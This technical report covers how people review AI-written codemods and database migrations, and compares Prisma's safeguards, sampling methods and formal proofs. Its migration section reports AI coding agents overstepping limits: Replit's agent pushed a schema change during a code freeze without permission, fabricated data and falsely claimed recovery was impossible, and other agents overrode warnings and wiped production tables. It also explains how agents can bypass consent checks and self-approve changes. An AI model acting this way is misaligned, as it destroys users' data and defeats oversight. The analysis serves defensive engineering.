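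Spotify, Google and Airbnb have not published a test of having a language model write migration scripts for review. Spotify comes close, because it uses scripts for simple migrations and its agent, Honk, for complex ones. It also plans to have Honk finish incomplete migrations. But it has not reported results comparing this combination with using Honk for everything. Slack tested a combination, but with a handwritten codemod and an old model.

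Google divided the work in a similar way when it adapted its software to run on Arm processors as well as the x86 processors it already used. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the project's 38,156 commits (saved sets of changes) by type. Google's tools for large-scale changes produced 95% of the 32,204 commits that changed build and release settings, but only about one in seven of the 378 that adapted the code itself. Google can approve low-risk large-scale changes centrally, without asking each team. Christopher and colleagues see AI as a way to automate many of the remaining tasks. The project shows that a very large migration can consist mostly of regular changes, though it wasn't an experiment on the mixed method.

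A team that combines the two methods has to decide when to stop extending the codemod. One way is to compare how much the reviewer would have to read. If a special case would add 30 lines to the codemod to cover five two-line edits, the reviewer has less to read when the agent makes those edits directly. If it would cover 500 such edits, the 30 lines are probably worth writing.

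## SQL migration files and agents that change databases

Running a migration file can delete values that exist nowhere else, whereas a programmer can usually use the project's history to restore source code that a codemod damaged. An agent can write a migration file for a person to review, but many database tools also let it change the schema directly.

### Live data and the limits of undo

A dry run shows every change that a codemod will make. A migration file's most important run is usually on a single production database, the one that serves real users. The reviewer reads the commands but can't see the rows they will act on. This line, for example, makes a phone number compulsory:

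`ALTER TABLE "user" ALTER COLUMN "phone" SET NOT NULL;`

It succeeds on an empty test database and fails in production if even one user has no phone number.

Many migration tools let the author write a second script that reverses the first. In *Looking at How Replit Agent Handles Databases* (Harrison, 2024), the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building apps, writes both scripts for a to-do list. The first adds a column for due dates, and the second drops it. Running the second script restores the old structure but deletes every due date users have entered since the first ran. If the first script had dropped a column, the second could only have recreated it empty.

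### Writing a file or pushing the schema

Prisma is a database tool for TypeScript programs. Its command `prisma db push` compares the schema described in the code with the actual database and immediately changes the database to match. According to Prisma's *Prototyping your schema*, the command writes no migration file, keeps no history and offers no preview. If the changes are likely to cause data loss, it stops unless the user adds the option `--accept-data-loss`. Prisma recommends the command for prototypes and advises teams to use migration files for databases whose data they want to keep.

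Drizzle, a similar tool, also has a push command that generates SQL and runs it without saving a file. The command can do a dry run. According to Drizzle, dozens of teams and solo developers use push as their main way to change production databases.

A push may run the same SQL that a generated file would contain, but somebody can correct a wrong guess in the file before it runs. Wrong guesses are common because comparing two schemas doesn't show what the programmer meant. If one column has disappeared and another has appeared, the programmer may have renamed the first, or deleted it and added the second.

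### Renaming a column

Prisma's *Customizing migrations* has an example with a misspelled column, `biograpy`. When a programmer corrects the spelling in the schema, version 6 of Prisma generates this migration:

```sql
ALTER TABLE "Profile" DROP COLUMN "biograpy",
ADD COLUMN "biography" TEXT NOT NULL;
```

The SQL is valid and produces the right schema, but it drops the column that holds users' biographies. If the table had any rows, PostgreSQL would reject the whole statement, including the drop, because the new column is required but has no default value. If an agent then fixed the error by adding `DEFAULT ''` to the new column, the migration would succeed and leave every user with a blank biography. An empty test database would accept both versions.

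A reviewer can spot this fault without seeing any data, and the correction is one line:

`ALTER TABLE "Profile" RENAME COLUMN "biograpy" TO "biography";`

This keeps the biographies but may briefly break the application, because the running version still asks for the old name until the team deploys a new one. For live applications, Prisma describes a slower sequence called expand and contract. Here it is for a column that changes from `bio` to `biography`:

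| Step | Database | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Add an optional column, `biography` | Reads and writes `bio` |
| Write both | No change | Reads `bio`, writes both columns |
| Copy | Copy `bio` into `biography` in existing rows | Reads `bio`, writes both columns |
| Switch | Make `bio` optional | Reads `biography`, then stops writing `bio` |
| Drop | Drop `bio` | Uses only `biography` |

Prisma's example makes both columns required, which causes two problems that the table corrects. Adding a required column without a default would fail on a database table that already has rows, and the database would reject new profiles once the application stopped writing `bio`.

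Only the last step destroys data. Just before the switch, while the application is still writing both columns, the team can count the rows where they differ:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM "Profile"
WHERE "bio" IS DISTINCT FROM "biography";
```

The answer should be zero. The reviewer also has to know when each file will run, because even a correct `DROP` statement causes damage if it runs before the switch.

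### Locks and backfills

Filling a new column in existing rows is called a backfill. Prisma's example does it with one statement:

`UPDATE "Profile" SET biography = bio;`

This works well for a few thousand rows but can cause trouble on a large table. PostgreSQL locks each row that the statement changes, so other operations can't change that row until the transaction ends. (A transaction is a group of changes that the database either completes or cancels together.) A user who tries to edit a profile during the backfill may have to wait until it finishes. Teams therefore often copy large tables in batches of, say, 10,000 rows, and finish each batch's transaction before starting the next.

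Prisma 8, released in 2026, makes it harder to backfill data in batches. According to Prisma's *Editing a migration*, each run of its `db migrate` command on PostgreSQL is a single transaction. This prevents half-finished migrations, but it also holds every lock until the end. Adding a column is quick, but it locks the whole table, even against reads. If the same transaction then fills 50 million rows at 50,000 rows a second, the application can't read the table for about 17 minutes. Moving the backfill to a second migration doesn't help if both run in the same command.

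Creating an index, which speeds up searches, causes a similar problem because the ordinary command blocks writes to the table while it runs. PostgreSQL has a version that allows writes, but Prisma 8's migrations can't use it because it can't run inside a transaction. A reviewer therefore needs to know the table's size, which the migration file doesn't show.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app by describing it to Replit's agent. Fortune reported on 23 July 2025 that the agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when Lemkin had forbidden any changes.

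heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports what the agent wrote to Lemkin afterwards. It had run `npm run db:push` without permission after finding that the database "appeared empty". Instructions in the project required it to show every proposed change and get permission first.

`npm run db:push` runs whatever command the project has defined as `db:push`. Here it was probably a schema push like Drizzle's, though neither report says so. If so, the agent bypassed the reviewed file at this step by applying the schema directly to the database before anyone saw the SQL.

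It is less clear whether this command deleted the data. The agent said the database already looked empty before the push, so an earlier action may have removed the records, or a query may have failed to find them. But the agent's account is unreliable, because it had produced fake data and false reports, and it told Lemkin that recovery was impossible although a backup existed. Reviewing a migration file would have exposed a destructive schema change, but the record doesn't show that this would have saved the data.

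Lemkin restored the records. heise adds that the app was a demo and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* describes the shared database as the biggest problem. Development and production both used it, so the agent could change live data while building the app. SaaStr had also given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.

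Harrison had shown eight months earlier that Replit's agent would write migration files with a little prompting. But an agent that writes migration files can still push changes directly to the database if it has access.

Replit has since separated the databases. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent can change the development database but can access production data only through a read-only copy. When users publish an app, Replit shows them the changes to the database structure and flags any that could remove data. They can test the app on a temporary copy of the production database with the changes applied, and Replit updates the production database only after they approve.

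Replit still compares two schemas when a user publishes, so it asks about renames. If the user doesn't confirm that a column was renamed, its data is lost. Many people use Replit because they don't program, and they may not know why the question matters.

### Eighty-seven tables and a disposable database

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article for Prisma, Madden (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to change one field in a schema and lost 87 tables. The project's settings pointed at the production database, and the tool didn't check for this. According to Madden, the agent overrode the tool's warning because the error messages named the option for doing so. Madden doesn't give the exact command, but by this account the override made the change directly, with no migration file for anyone to approve.

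Other losses have happened before there was any change to review. Prisma 7 and earlier can plan a migration using a "shadow database", a disposable copy that Prisma wipes and rebuilds from the migration history. If someone gives the production database's address as the shadow database's, Prisma wipes production. The AI Incident Database lists a July 2026 report that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 did this while repairing a schema, and Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The developer had given the agent access to production, and later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

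People make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reports losing every table in a production database that had 66 applied migrations. The migration history didn't prevent the loss, because the command was only meant to compare schemas.

### Asking for consent in Prisma 6.15

In version 6.15, Prisma (2025) added a safeguard for coding agents. The command-line tool tries to detect whether Claude Code, Cursor, Replit or one of several other agents started it. If a detected agent tries to force a database reset, Prisma refuses and prints instructions for the agent. The instructions, listed in Prisma's *reset*, are to explain the action, warn that it destroys all data, find out whether the database is for development or production, and ask the user for explicit consent.

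After the user agrees, the agent records the consent in the setting `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again. Since the agent fills in this setting itself, Prisma can't verify that a person agreed. The safeguard will probably stop an agent that follows instructions but has misjudged the situation. It is weaker against an agent that is ignoring instructions, as Replit's was.

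It also covers only Prisma's own commands. *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md* (Sundarani, 2026), also written for Prisma, acknowledges that an agent can still delete a table by sending SQL through another program.

### Checks inside a Prisma 8 migration

Prisma 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. Programmers describe the tables and columns their application needs in a file called the contract. Prisma plans a migration by comparing two versions of this file, without connecting to a database, which removes the step that wiped production databases in the shadow-database reports.

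Prisma's *How migrations work* describes the other protections. Each migration names the version of the contract it starts from and the version it produces, and a marker in the database records which version that database matches. Each operation in the migration also has a label and can have checks that run before and after it. Prisma's example adds a compulsory display name to a table of users:

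| Operation | Label | Check before | Check after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an optional column | Additive | The column doesn't exist | The column exists, with the right type |
| Fill in existing rows | Data | At least one name is missing | No name is missing |
| Make the column compulsory | Widening | No name is missing | The column is compulsory |

The fourth label, "destructive", covers operations that can lose data, such as dropping a column. Prisma runs the second check first and skips the operation if it passes, since the change is already in place. Otherwise it runs the first check, makes the change and runs the second check again. If either of these checks fails, the run stops. PostgreSQL then undoes the whole run, but MongoDB, which stores documents instead of tables, may keep the changes made so far. At the end, Prisma compares the database's structure with the contract.

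These checks are good at catching databases that somebody has altered by hand and migrations that an earlier run left unfinished. They don't test whether the new data is correct. In Prisma's example, the backfill amounts to this:

```sql
UPDATE "user" SET "displayName" = 'Anonymous'
WHERE "displayName" IS NULL;
```

Any value would satisfy the second check. Prisma's guide also shows how to fill a column from another one, with an example that copies each user's email address into `displayName`. If the application shows display names publicly, this migration would publish every user's email address and still pass every check. A reviewer could see the problem in one line of the SQL.

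A wrong backfill can also be irreversible. Another example in the guide replaces the yes-or-no column `isAdmin` with a text column, `role`. One update gives administrators the role "admin", a second gives everybody else the role "member", and the migration then drops `isAdmin`. If an agent leaves out the first update, every user becomes a member, so no role is missing and the checks pass. The drop then deletes the only record of who the administrators were. Prisma warns about the drop, but the reviewer expects that warning, and it doesn't reveal the missing update.

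The safeguards have these limits:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | A database at a different version | The wrong database at the right version |
| Check before | A column that already exists, or missing values in a column about to become compulsory | Existing values that are wrong |
| Check after | An operation that didn't finish its work | A wrong value that satisfies the check |
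| Label | A dropped column or a risky type change | Wrong values from a backfill, or a wrong label that the author gave to handwritten SQL |
| Comparison with the contract | A structure that differs from the plan | Wrong or missing rows |

If the settings name the wrong database, a migration will refuse to run only if the two databases are at different versions. Madden's claim that it will refuse leaves out this condition, which is why the first row matters. Production and a test database are often at the same version until the team applies the next migration. If an agent means to try that migration on the test database but connects to production, production has the version marker the migration requires, so the migration runs.

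A label helps only if somebody acts on it. When a plan would lose data, Prisma prompts the author to choose an option. Prisma's *migration plan* lists `--rename`, which keeps the rows, and `--delete`, which allows the loss. This is better than silently generating a drop, but an agent can choose the option itself, and the later command `db migrate` runs destructive operations without prompting for confirmation. A team could instead set its deployment system to require a person's approval for any migration with a destructive or data label.

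Some mistakes appear only after the checks have run. Prisma's *Expand-and-contract migrations* replaces a yes-or-no column called `published` with a `status` column. The planner gives the new column the default "Draft" and specifies no backfill, so without a correction every published post would become a draft. The guide adds a backfill and a check that compares the two columns, which is much better than checking for missing values. But the old application keeps writing only `published` until the team deploys the new one. If somebody publishes a post between the check and that deployment, its status stays "Draft", and dropping `published` removes the record that it was published. Writing both columns for a while, as in the `bio` example, would prevent this.

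Reviewers also have to know where to find the SQL. Prisma's *Generating a migration* notes that a migration is now a directory without a SQL file. The author edits a TypeScript program, which writes the SQL to a second file, `ops.json`. In the guide about `published`, the summary command `migration show` lists the backfill only by name, so a reviewer has to open `ops.json` to read the line most likely to be wrong. In September 2026, Prisma published a reply to critics concerned that its migrations hide the SQL.

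Prisma 8 still has a command, `db update`, that changes a database to match the contract without a migration file. Its `-y` option accepts the data losses listed in the current plan. Madden argues that emptying a database this way would require emptying the contract first, where reviewers would see it. But an agent can edit the contract locally and run `db update -y` before anyone reviews the edit.

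Almost all of this evidence comes from Prisma. The AI Incident Database and user reports independently confirm that shadow databases are dangerous, but there appears to be no independent test of how many bad migrations Prisma 8 stops. The case for removing dangerous commands is stronger than the case for the checks, because removing commands doesn't depend on how well an agent writes the checks.

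### Comparing the old data with the new

A more demanding test is to compare the migrated data with the original. *AptMQL-Bench* (Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic, 2026) did this when converting 21 databases from SQL tables to MongoDB documents for a language model benchmark. The conversion may combine several tables into one collection of documents and repeat one row in several places.

A coding agent first designs the new structure, and a reviewer checks the design. For each collection, the agent then writes a Python script that moves the data, and pairs of queries. One query in each pair reads the old database and the other reads the new one, and both must return the same results. If the results differ, the reviewer investigates and has the agent fix the script and run it again.

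The agent derives these queries from the design, so they can't reveal a column that the design left out. If a shop's design included the star rating and text of each review but not the date, every pair of queries would agree even though the dates were missing.

A second, ready-made script therefore checks every column of the old database and flags any value it can't find in the new one. Many flags are harmless, such as those for dates stored in a different format. The agent looks at the data behind each flag and separates intended changes from real losses, and the reviewer examines only the real losses.

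Nguyen and colleagues report that all 21 databases were migrated without data loss. An older method, which nests tables automatically according to the links between them, failed completely on six of the databases and lost up to 25.9% of the rows in others. The reviewer, who had more than two years of experience with MongoDB, spent an average of about 27 minutes on each of the 11 databases with recorded review times, including 12 minutes on the overall design. These times were estimated, not measured.

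The weak point is that the agent sorts the flags, and if it mistakes a real loss for an intended change, the reviewer never sees the loss. The task was also easier than migrating a live database. The originals stayed intact and nobody was editing them, so the agent could correct a script and start again.

The same idea can still help with a live database if the comparison runs before the migration deletes the old data. In the `isAdmin` example, one query could count the administrators in the old column and another could count those in the new one. If the agent had left out the first update, the second count would be zero, and the team could stop before dropping `isAdmin`.

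### Who writes the migration and who runs it

Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the production password from opening its own connection and running any command. Prisma 8 can refuse a command that deletes every row in a table, but only if the command goes through Prisma. It can also detect later that somebody has changed the database's structure without a migration. But if an agent deletes all the rows through another program, this check misses the deletion because the structure hasn't changed.

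Sundarani recommends keeping production credentials away from agents and giving them throwaway databases to test migrations on. Testing on an empty database shows whether the SQL runs but misses problems that depend on existing data. Testing on a copy of production, like the one in Replit's preview, can catch many of these problems.

A team can let an agent write migrations without letting it run them on the production database. The agent writes the migration and tests it on a copy of the database, a person reviews it, and a deployment system that the agent doesn't control runs exactly the version the person approved. Prisma has announced a service like this, the Migration Runner, for databases it hosts. It would test a migration on a duplicate of the production database and make a backup before running it on the original. The agent would hold an access token for the service instead of the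 database password.

This keeps the agent from sending arbitrary SQL, but if the same token can start a migration in production, the agent can run one that nobody has reviewed. It can also get around review without the password if it can approve its own pull request or edit the deployment system's settings.

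## Reviewing a rule by people, by tests and by proof

Most of the workflows described so far end with a person approving a rule, script or migration file, but it is unclear how many faults that person would find. Cummins and colleagues called their transforms easy to inspect but didn't test this, and none of the other studies above measured how well people find faults in a rule that a model wrote. In the closest experiment, which is from 2015 and involved no language model, students found more mistakes in repetitive edits when they reviewed them using a pattern than when they read ordinary diffs.

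### Critics against ordinary diffs

*Interactive Code Review for Systematic Changes* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2015) tests Critics, a tool that runs inside the Eclipse code editor. *Critics*, a paper by Zhang, Song and Kim, illustrates the tool with an invented pizza shop. Alice, a programmer, has replaced commands that print messages with calls to log4j, a logging library, and Barry is reviewing her diff. Barry selects one edit that he has checked, and the tool turns it into a template with the old code on one side and the new code on the other. He can then replace names in the template with placeholders, or remove surrounding lines that don't matter.

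Critics searches the old version of the program for the old code and the new version for the new code. If a method matches both, Alice changed it in the expected way. If it matches only the old code, she either edited it wrongly or forgot to change it. In the pizza shop example, Critics lists the method `bake`, which Alice forgot to change, so it doesn't appear in her diff.

Twelve students each reviewed two real patches to Eclipse's own Java tools, one with Critics and the other with Eclipse's ordinary diff and text search. The simple patch had 190 changed lines and the complex one had 680. The students had to find all the edits similar to a given one, an edit that didn't fit the pattern, and the places the programmer had missed. Zhang (2019), in *Leveraging Program Commonalities and Variations for Systematic Software Development and Maintenance*, gives the number of correct answers:

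| Task | Simple patch, Critics | Simple patch, diff | Complex patch, Critics | Complex patch, diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar edits | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Inconsistent edit | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Missing edits | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Average time (min:sec) | 18:32 | 20:24 | 20:20 | 30:53 |

With Critics, the students gave 33 correct answers out of 36, compared with 20 out of 36 with diffs. That is 65% more, although the 2015 paper reports 47.3% more. The dissertation's text also gives lower counts for diffs than its table. For example, the text lists 4 of 12 students as finding the missing edits, while the table lists 7. Perhaps some students chose the right multiple-choice answer without finding every location.

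The evidence that Critics saves time is weaker. The 2015 paper reports a saving of 31.9%, but reviews took an average of about 19 minutes with Critics and 26 with diffs, so Critics saved 24% and diffs took 32% longer. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12), while the students' advantage in finding inconsistent and missing edits was statistically significant.

The experiment was small, and its questions covered exactly what Critics reports. The students also didn't know Eclipse's code. Six Salesforce employees tried the tool on their own team's patches, which had between 484 and 2,224 changed lines, and all six wanted it in their code review system. One said the team relied on its tests to reveal forgotten places and that this "does not work very well". The employees were interviewed after 20 to 30 minutes of use, so their answers give little evidence of how many faults Critics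 would catch in daily work.

Reviewing a model's codemod also differs from using Critics, whose users built the pattern themselves from an edit they already understood. Building the pattern was the hard part. Four students took longer because they couldn't decide what to generalize, and on the complex patch they often stopped after two or three attempts with a template that was still too narrow. A model could save this work by proposing the template, but the reviewer would then have to understand a pattern they hadn't chosen.

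The result for missing edits is even harder to apply to codemods. Critics found missing edits where a programmer, editing by hand, had skipped code that fitted the pattern. A codemod engine changes everything that fits its pattern, so the same search afterwards would find nothing.

### Semantic patches in Linux commit messages

Linux kernel developers have long reviewed rules and diffs together. They use Coccinelle, a tool for C code first released in 2008, whose rules look like diffs with metavariables. Its developers call such a rule a semantic patch. Lawall (2017), in *Coccinelle*, gives an example that looks like this with more descriptive names:

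```
@@
expression buf, size, flags;
@@
- buf = kmalloc(size, flags);
+ buf = kzalloc(size, flags);
...
- memset(buf, 0, size);
```

The old code reserves memory with `kmalloc` and later zeroes it with `memset`. `kzalloc` does both. The three dots stand for any code between the two calls. The metavariable `size` appears in both calls, so the rule applies only where `memset` clears the same number of bytes that `kmalloc` reserved.

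A careful reader can also see that code between the two calls might store a value in the new memory. `memset` would have erased that value, but after the change it stays. Such code would be odd and was probably already a bug, but the reviewer can look for it in the diffs.

Developers who use Coccinelle often paste the semantic patch into the commit message, above the diffs it produced. Reviewers can read either one. They can also run the semantic patch themselves to check that it produces the same diffs, which would reveal any edits made by hand.

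Lawall and Muller report in a 2018 paper, also titled *Coccinelle*, that the tool has led to over 6,000 commits to the Linux kernel. According to Lawall, 88 kernel developers had made at least one commit that changed 100 files, and 44% of them had also used Coccinelle. So the kernel's maintainers accept changes made this way. The figures don't show how many reviewers read the rules, or whether those who did found more faults.

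The blog post *Tips for large-scale codemods* recommends the same habit for simpler tools. It advises programmers to put the full search-and-replace command in the commit title and to keep automatic and manual edits in separate commits. If the codebase changes before the codemod is approved, the programmer discards the automatic commit and runs the command again, which avoids conflicts and also changes any new matches. The reviewer has already approved the command by then, but should look at the diffs for the new matches, since they haven't seen those.

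### Two scripts written by models

There are also anecdotes about people reviewing codemods that models wrote. Codegen asked the coding agent Devin to delete all the dead code (code that nothing uses) from its codebase. Devin wrote a codemod and kept extending it to handle tests, decorators and indirect references. The final version changed over 40 files, and the resulting code passed the linter and the tests.

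Codegen considers this codemod easy to review, but passing tests are weak evidence that deleted code was dead. Suppose a program finds the right function for an event by building its name:

`getattr(handlers, "on_" + event)`

A function called `on_refund` then looks unused, because its name appears nowhere else. Deleting it breaks no test unless a test triggers a refund. Someone who knows the program might notice the deletion in a diff, but in the codemod they would see only the general procedure for finding unused functions. Each special case that Devin added also made the codemod longer.

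The other anecdote comes from Calm, which makes meditation and health apps. In *Using AI to Script Code Modifications*, Caicedo describes moving over a thousand pieces of on-screen text from one translation library to another. Migrating about 3% of them by hand had taken a few hours. Caicedo knew of jscodeshift but didn't want to learn it, so he had a chatbot write the script from a list of steps with examples.

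Caicedo ran the script on a file, looked at the output and found two faults. The script couldn't convert one kind of import, and it did two steps in the wrong order. One step had to find references such as `common:greeting.morning` and use the part before the colon to add an import. But an earlier step had already replaced the colon with a dot, so the script found none and added no imports. Caicedo corrected both faults and ran the script again. Moderne's Jackson recipe had the same kind of ordering fault.

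He reviewed the script mainly through its output, which makes sense for someone who doesn't know the tool. This worked because the faults were common enough to appear in the first file he tried. A fault that affects one place in 16, like the one in the YAML rule, could easily not appear in the first few files.

### What twenty diffs can show

The Comby rule that replaced `yaml.load` with `safe_load` changed 192 calls and broke 12 of them. Suppose a reviewer picks 20 of the 192 diffs at random. The chance that the first is fine is 180/192. If it is, the chance for the second is 179/191, and so on for 20 diffs:

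180/192 × 179/191 × … × 161/173 ≈ 0.26

The sample has about a 74% chance of containing at least one broken call, so about one reviewer in four would see nothing wrong. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of 42 diffs.

This assumes that the reviewer recognises a broken call on sight. The line `yaml.safe_load(f, Loader=yaml.FullLoader)` looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't remember that `safe_load` takes one argument. If the reviewer notices each broken call only half the time, the chance of finding the fault in 20 diffs falls to about 48%.

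In practice the reviewer doesn't know how many changes are wrong. If a share p of them is wrong, the chance of seeing k correct diffs in a row is roughly (1 − p)^k. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is:

p ≈ 3/k

This is a 95% confidence bound, because if the true error rate were any higher, a clean sample would occur less than 5% of the time. For 20 clean diffs the bound is 15%, or 13.9% without the approximation, so as many as 27 of the 192 calls could still be broken.

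To lower the bound to 1%, the reviewer would have to read 300 diffs and find no errors, and this rule produced fewer than 300. For a codemod with 10,000 changes, reading only 300 saves a lot of work, but a 1% error rate would still mean 100 wrong changes. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to rule out rare faults, though it catches common ones well.

Grouping the matches by their shape works much better here. A dry run in Comby can list the code that each hole captured, and a short script can sort the calls by the number of arguments. There are two groups:

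| Shape of the call | Places | Result of reading one |
|---|---|---|
| `yaml.load(…)` | 180 | Looks correct |
| `yaml.load(…, Loader=…)` | 12 | Reveals the fault in all 12 |

The reviewer can find the problem by reading one or two diffs from the small group and checking which arguments `safe_load` accepts. They can spend the rest of their time on the large group.

Grouping may also help reviewers understand a change. *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review* (Tao and Kim, 2015) examined 453 changes to open-source projects and found that up to 29% mixed separate issues. When a tool split such changes into groups of related edits, reviewers understood them significantly better in a similar amount of time.

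The reviewer has to choose the groups sensibly, because sorting by the exact text of the argument would put `f`, `file` and `open(path)` in separate groups and leave dozens to read. Grouping also can't reveal a fault that doesn't affect the shape of the code. The pandas rule that replaced `read_table` with `read_csv` broke calls that looked just like the ones it converted correctly. In the YAML example, a call that loads a configuration file with custom tags looks the same as the other 179 calls in its group.

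### Finding the places a rule missed

A reviewer can't find the eight `load(f)` calls by sampling or grouping the 192 diffs, and needs a separate, broader search. One method is to look for files that import PyYAML, and *Tips for large-scale codemods* describes several others.

In a language with a type checker, a programmer can temporarily rename the old function where it is defined. The type checker then reports an error at each place that uses the old name, including calls that look unusual. The programmer can compare this list with the dry run.

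The programmer can also edit the old function to record which line called it, and then run the project's tests. For the YAML example, the programmer would edit `load` in a local copy of PyYAML. The log would include the eight short calls because they run the same function, whatever it is named in the file. It would also include calls from inside PyYAML, since `safe_load` calls `load`, and the programmer would have to ignore those.

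The log covers only code that the tests run, but it can still help estimate how much the rule missed. Suppose the tests reach 150 of the 200 calls, and six of those 150 aren't in the dry run. Then the rule has missed about 4% of the calls it should have changed, or about eight of the 200. This estimate is reliable only if the tests reach the missed calls about as often as the others. If the short form of the import is common only in old, untested scripts, the real number will be higher.

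Recording calls in production covers some code that tests miss, although it can slow the program down. After the migration, a team can leave a check in the old function that fails in tests and only logs an error in production. Any missed call that users trigger will then appear in the log. But with a security problem such as `yaml.load`, it's better to find the remaining calls before an attacker does.

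### One repeated mistake or twelve different ones

Reviewing 20 diffs would have very different effects for a rule and for a model that edits directly, even if each made 12 mistakes in 192 changes. In the YAML rule, all 12 mistakes have the same cause, so if the sample contains one of them, the reviewer corrects the rule and repairs them all. There is a 26% chance that the sample contains none and all 12 remain, so on average about three mistakes remain after the review.

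Suppose that a model edited each place directly and made 12 unrelated mistakes, such as a dropped argument in one file and a changed default in another. A sample of 20 diffs still has a 74% chance of including at least one mistake. But it includes only 1.25 on average, and correcting those leaves nearly 11. To find the rest, the reviewer has to read the other 172 diffs.

A corrected rule is also easy to check. The reviewer can run it and compare its output with the previous dry run. The 180 good changes should be identical, leaving only 12 to read. If a team instead improves an agent's prompt and runs the agent again, any of the 192 edits may come out differently, including ones a reviewer has already approved.

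Real direct edits fall somewhere between these extremes. The same model edits every place from the same prompt, so it may repeat a mistake, as Spotify's Honk did when it chose the wrong replacement fields. A reviewer who notices this can search for similar edits, but without a rule they can't be sure the search finds them all.

The more special cases a codemod contains, the more its mistakes resemble those of direct edits. A mistake in a two-line rule affects every instance of a certain kind of code. In Spotify's 20,000-line script, a mistake in the code for one rare case might affect only three projects, and correcting it wouldn't reveal the mistakes in other cases.

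If reviewers miss a fault in a rule, the rule puts that fault in every matching file on the same day. If the fault causes a crash, somebody will probably notice quickly and the team can undo the whole change. A silent fault, like the one in SPELL's encryption rule, may stay in every file.

### Proving a rule for every input

Some rules are so restricted that a program can check them for every possible input. The best examples come from compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. The LLVM compiler has over 50,000 lines of code for peephole optimizations, which are rules that replace a few instructions with more efficient ones. Each rule has a pattern, a replacement and sometimes a condition, like the transformation rules in Semgrep or GritQL.

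Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, give a classic example. Multiplying by a power of two is the same as shifting a binary number to the left, which is usually faster:

If C is a power of two, `x × C` becomes `x << log2(C)`

A tool called Alive2 can check such a rule. It turns the old and new instructions into logical formulas and has a solver search for an input for which they give different results. If the rule had no condition, the solver could return x = 1 and C = 6. The old code gives 6, but the new code gives 4 if it rounds the logarithm down to 2. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rule is correct for all inputs of the size checked. Tests can't show this because two 64-bit numbers have more than 10^38 possible combinations.

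Alive2 also checks that the new instructions don't introduce undefined behaviour, where the language allows the program to do anything. It follows loops only for a limited number of iterations, but peephole rules of this kind contain no loops.

Liao and colleagues use Alive2 to check rules that a model proposes. Their system, LPG, starts from one concrete optimization and generalizes it, much as the models in Allain and colleagues' study wrote a rule from one diff. One example starts from this fact:

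`(16 & (2 << x)) != 0` is true only when `x == 3`

The model replaces 2 and 16 with any two powers of two, C1 and C2. In binary, each is a 1 followed by zeros. The shift moves the 1 in C1 to the left, and the test is true when that 1 lines up with the 1 in C2. So in general, x must equal the number of zeros at the end of C2 minus the number at the end of C1. For 16 and 2, that is 4 − 1 = 3.

Hydra, an older tool that searches for rules without a language model, also generalized this example. But its rule requires the second constant to be exactly eight times the first, so the answer is always 3. Alive2 would accept both rules because both are correct, but Hydra's misses most of the cases. A proof rules out wrong changes caused by over-matching, but it doesn't reveal under-matching.

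After replacing the constants, LPG has the model replace fixed pieces of code with holes, loosen the conditions and extend the rule to numbers of other sizes. It keeps a new version only if Alive2 accepts it and another tool estimates that it still saves work for the processor. With Gemini 3 Pro, it succeeded on most of the optimizations:

| Kind of optimization | Cases | LPG | Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|
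| Integers | 81 | 74 | 35 |
| Floating-point numbers | 16 | 12 | Not supported |
| Memory | 5 | 4 | Not supported |
| All | 102 | 90 | – |

Where both tools produced an integer rule, LPG's rule was strictly more general in 22 cases and Hydra's in two. Memorization alone probably doesn't explain the model's success, since 62 of the 102 cases came from problems reported after its training data ended, and it succeeded on 54 of those.

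With a weaker model, the system succeeds on fewer cases, but the rules it accepts are no less safe. Four versions of the open model Qwen3 succeeded on between 28 and 53 of the same 62 cases. Every accepted rule had passed the same checks, so a reviewer has no reason to trust the weakest model's rules less.

One of the rules generalized an optimization about which an LLVM maintainer had written, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." Liao and colleagues posted LPG's version, and the maintainer agreed that it was correct and general. The rule has three conditions, one of which involves counting the 1s in a binary number. Few people could be confident that it is correct just from reading it, but with a proof they can concentrate on whether it is useful.

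Alive2 can't prove a rule for numbers of every size at once, so LPG checks each size separately, up to 64 bits. When a check takes too long, LPG tries a smaller size, such as 8 bits instead of 16. A proof at the smaller size is weaker evidence. For example, `x & 255` equals `x` for every 8-bit number, but not for larger ones such as 256.

Floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions, are especially difficult. LPG failed on a quarter of these cases, compared with about 9% of the integer cases. For example, replacing `2 * x + C == 0` with `x == -C / 2` is wrong if C is the smallest positive number the format can hold, because half of C rounds to zero. The new test would then accept x = 0, and the old one wouldn't. The model did find the two conditions that make this rule correct, one of which excludes values that lose precision when halved.

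It isn't clear how much a failed proof helps a model. LPG returns Alive2's counterexamples to the model in its first stage, but the results don't isolate the effect of this feedback. Slides from a talk about a similar system (LLVM, 2025) report that returning syntax errors worked but returning counterexamples "does not work, at all". Newer models may make better use of counterexamples.

Alive2 can check direct edits too. *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026) trains a small model to rewrite LLVM code directly, using Alive2's results as part of the reward. A rewrite that passes Alive2's check is as trustworthy as one made by a proven rule. But the proof covers only that piece of code, so each new rewrite needs its own check, which may fail or time out. The compiler can apply a proven rule to any number of programs without checking again.

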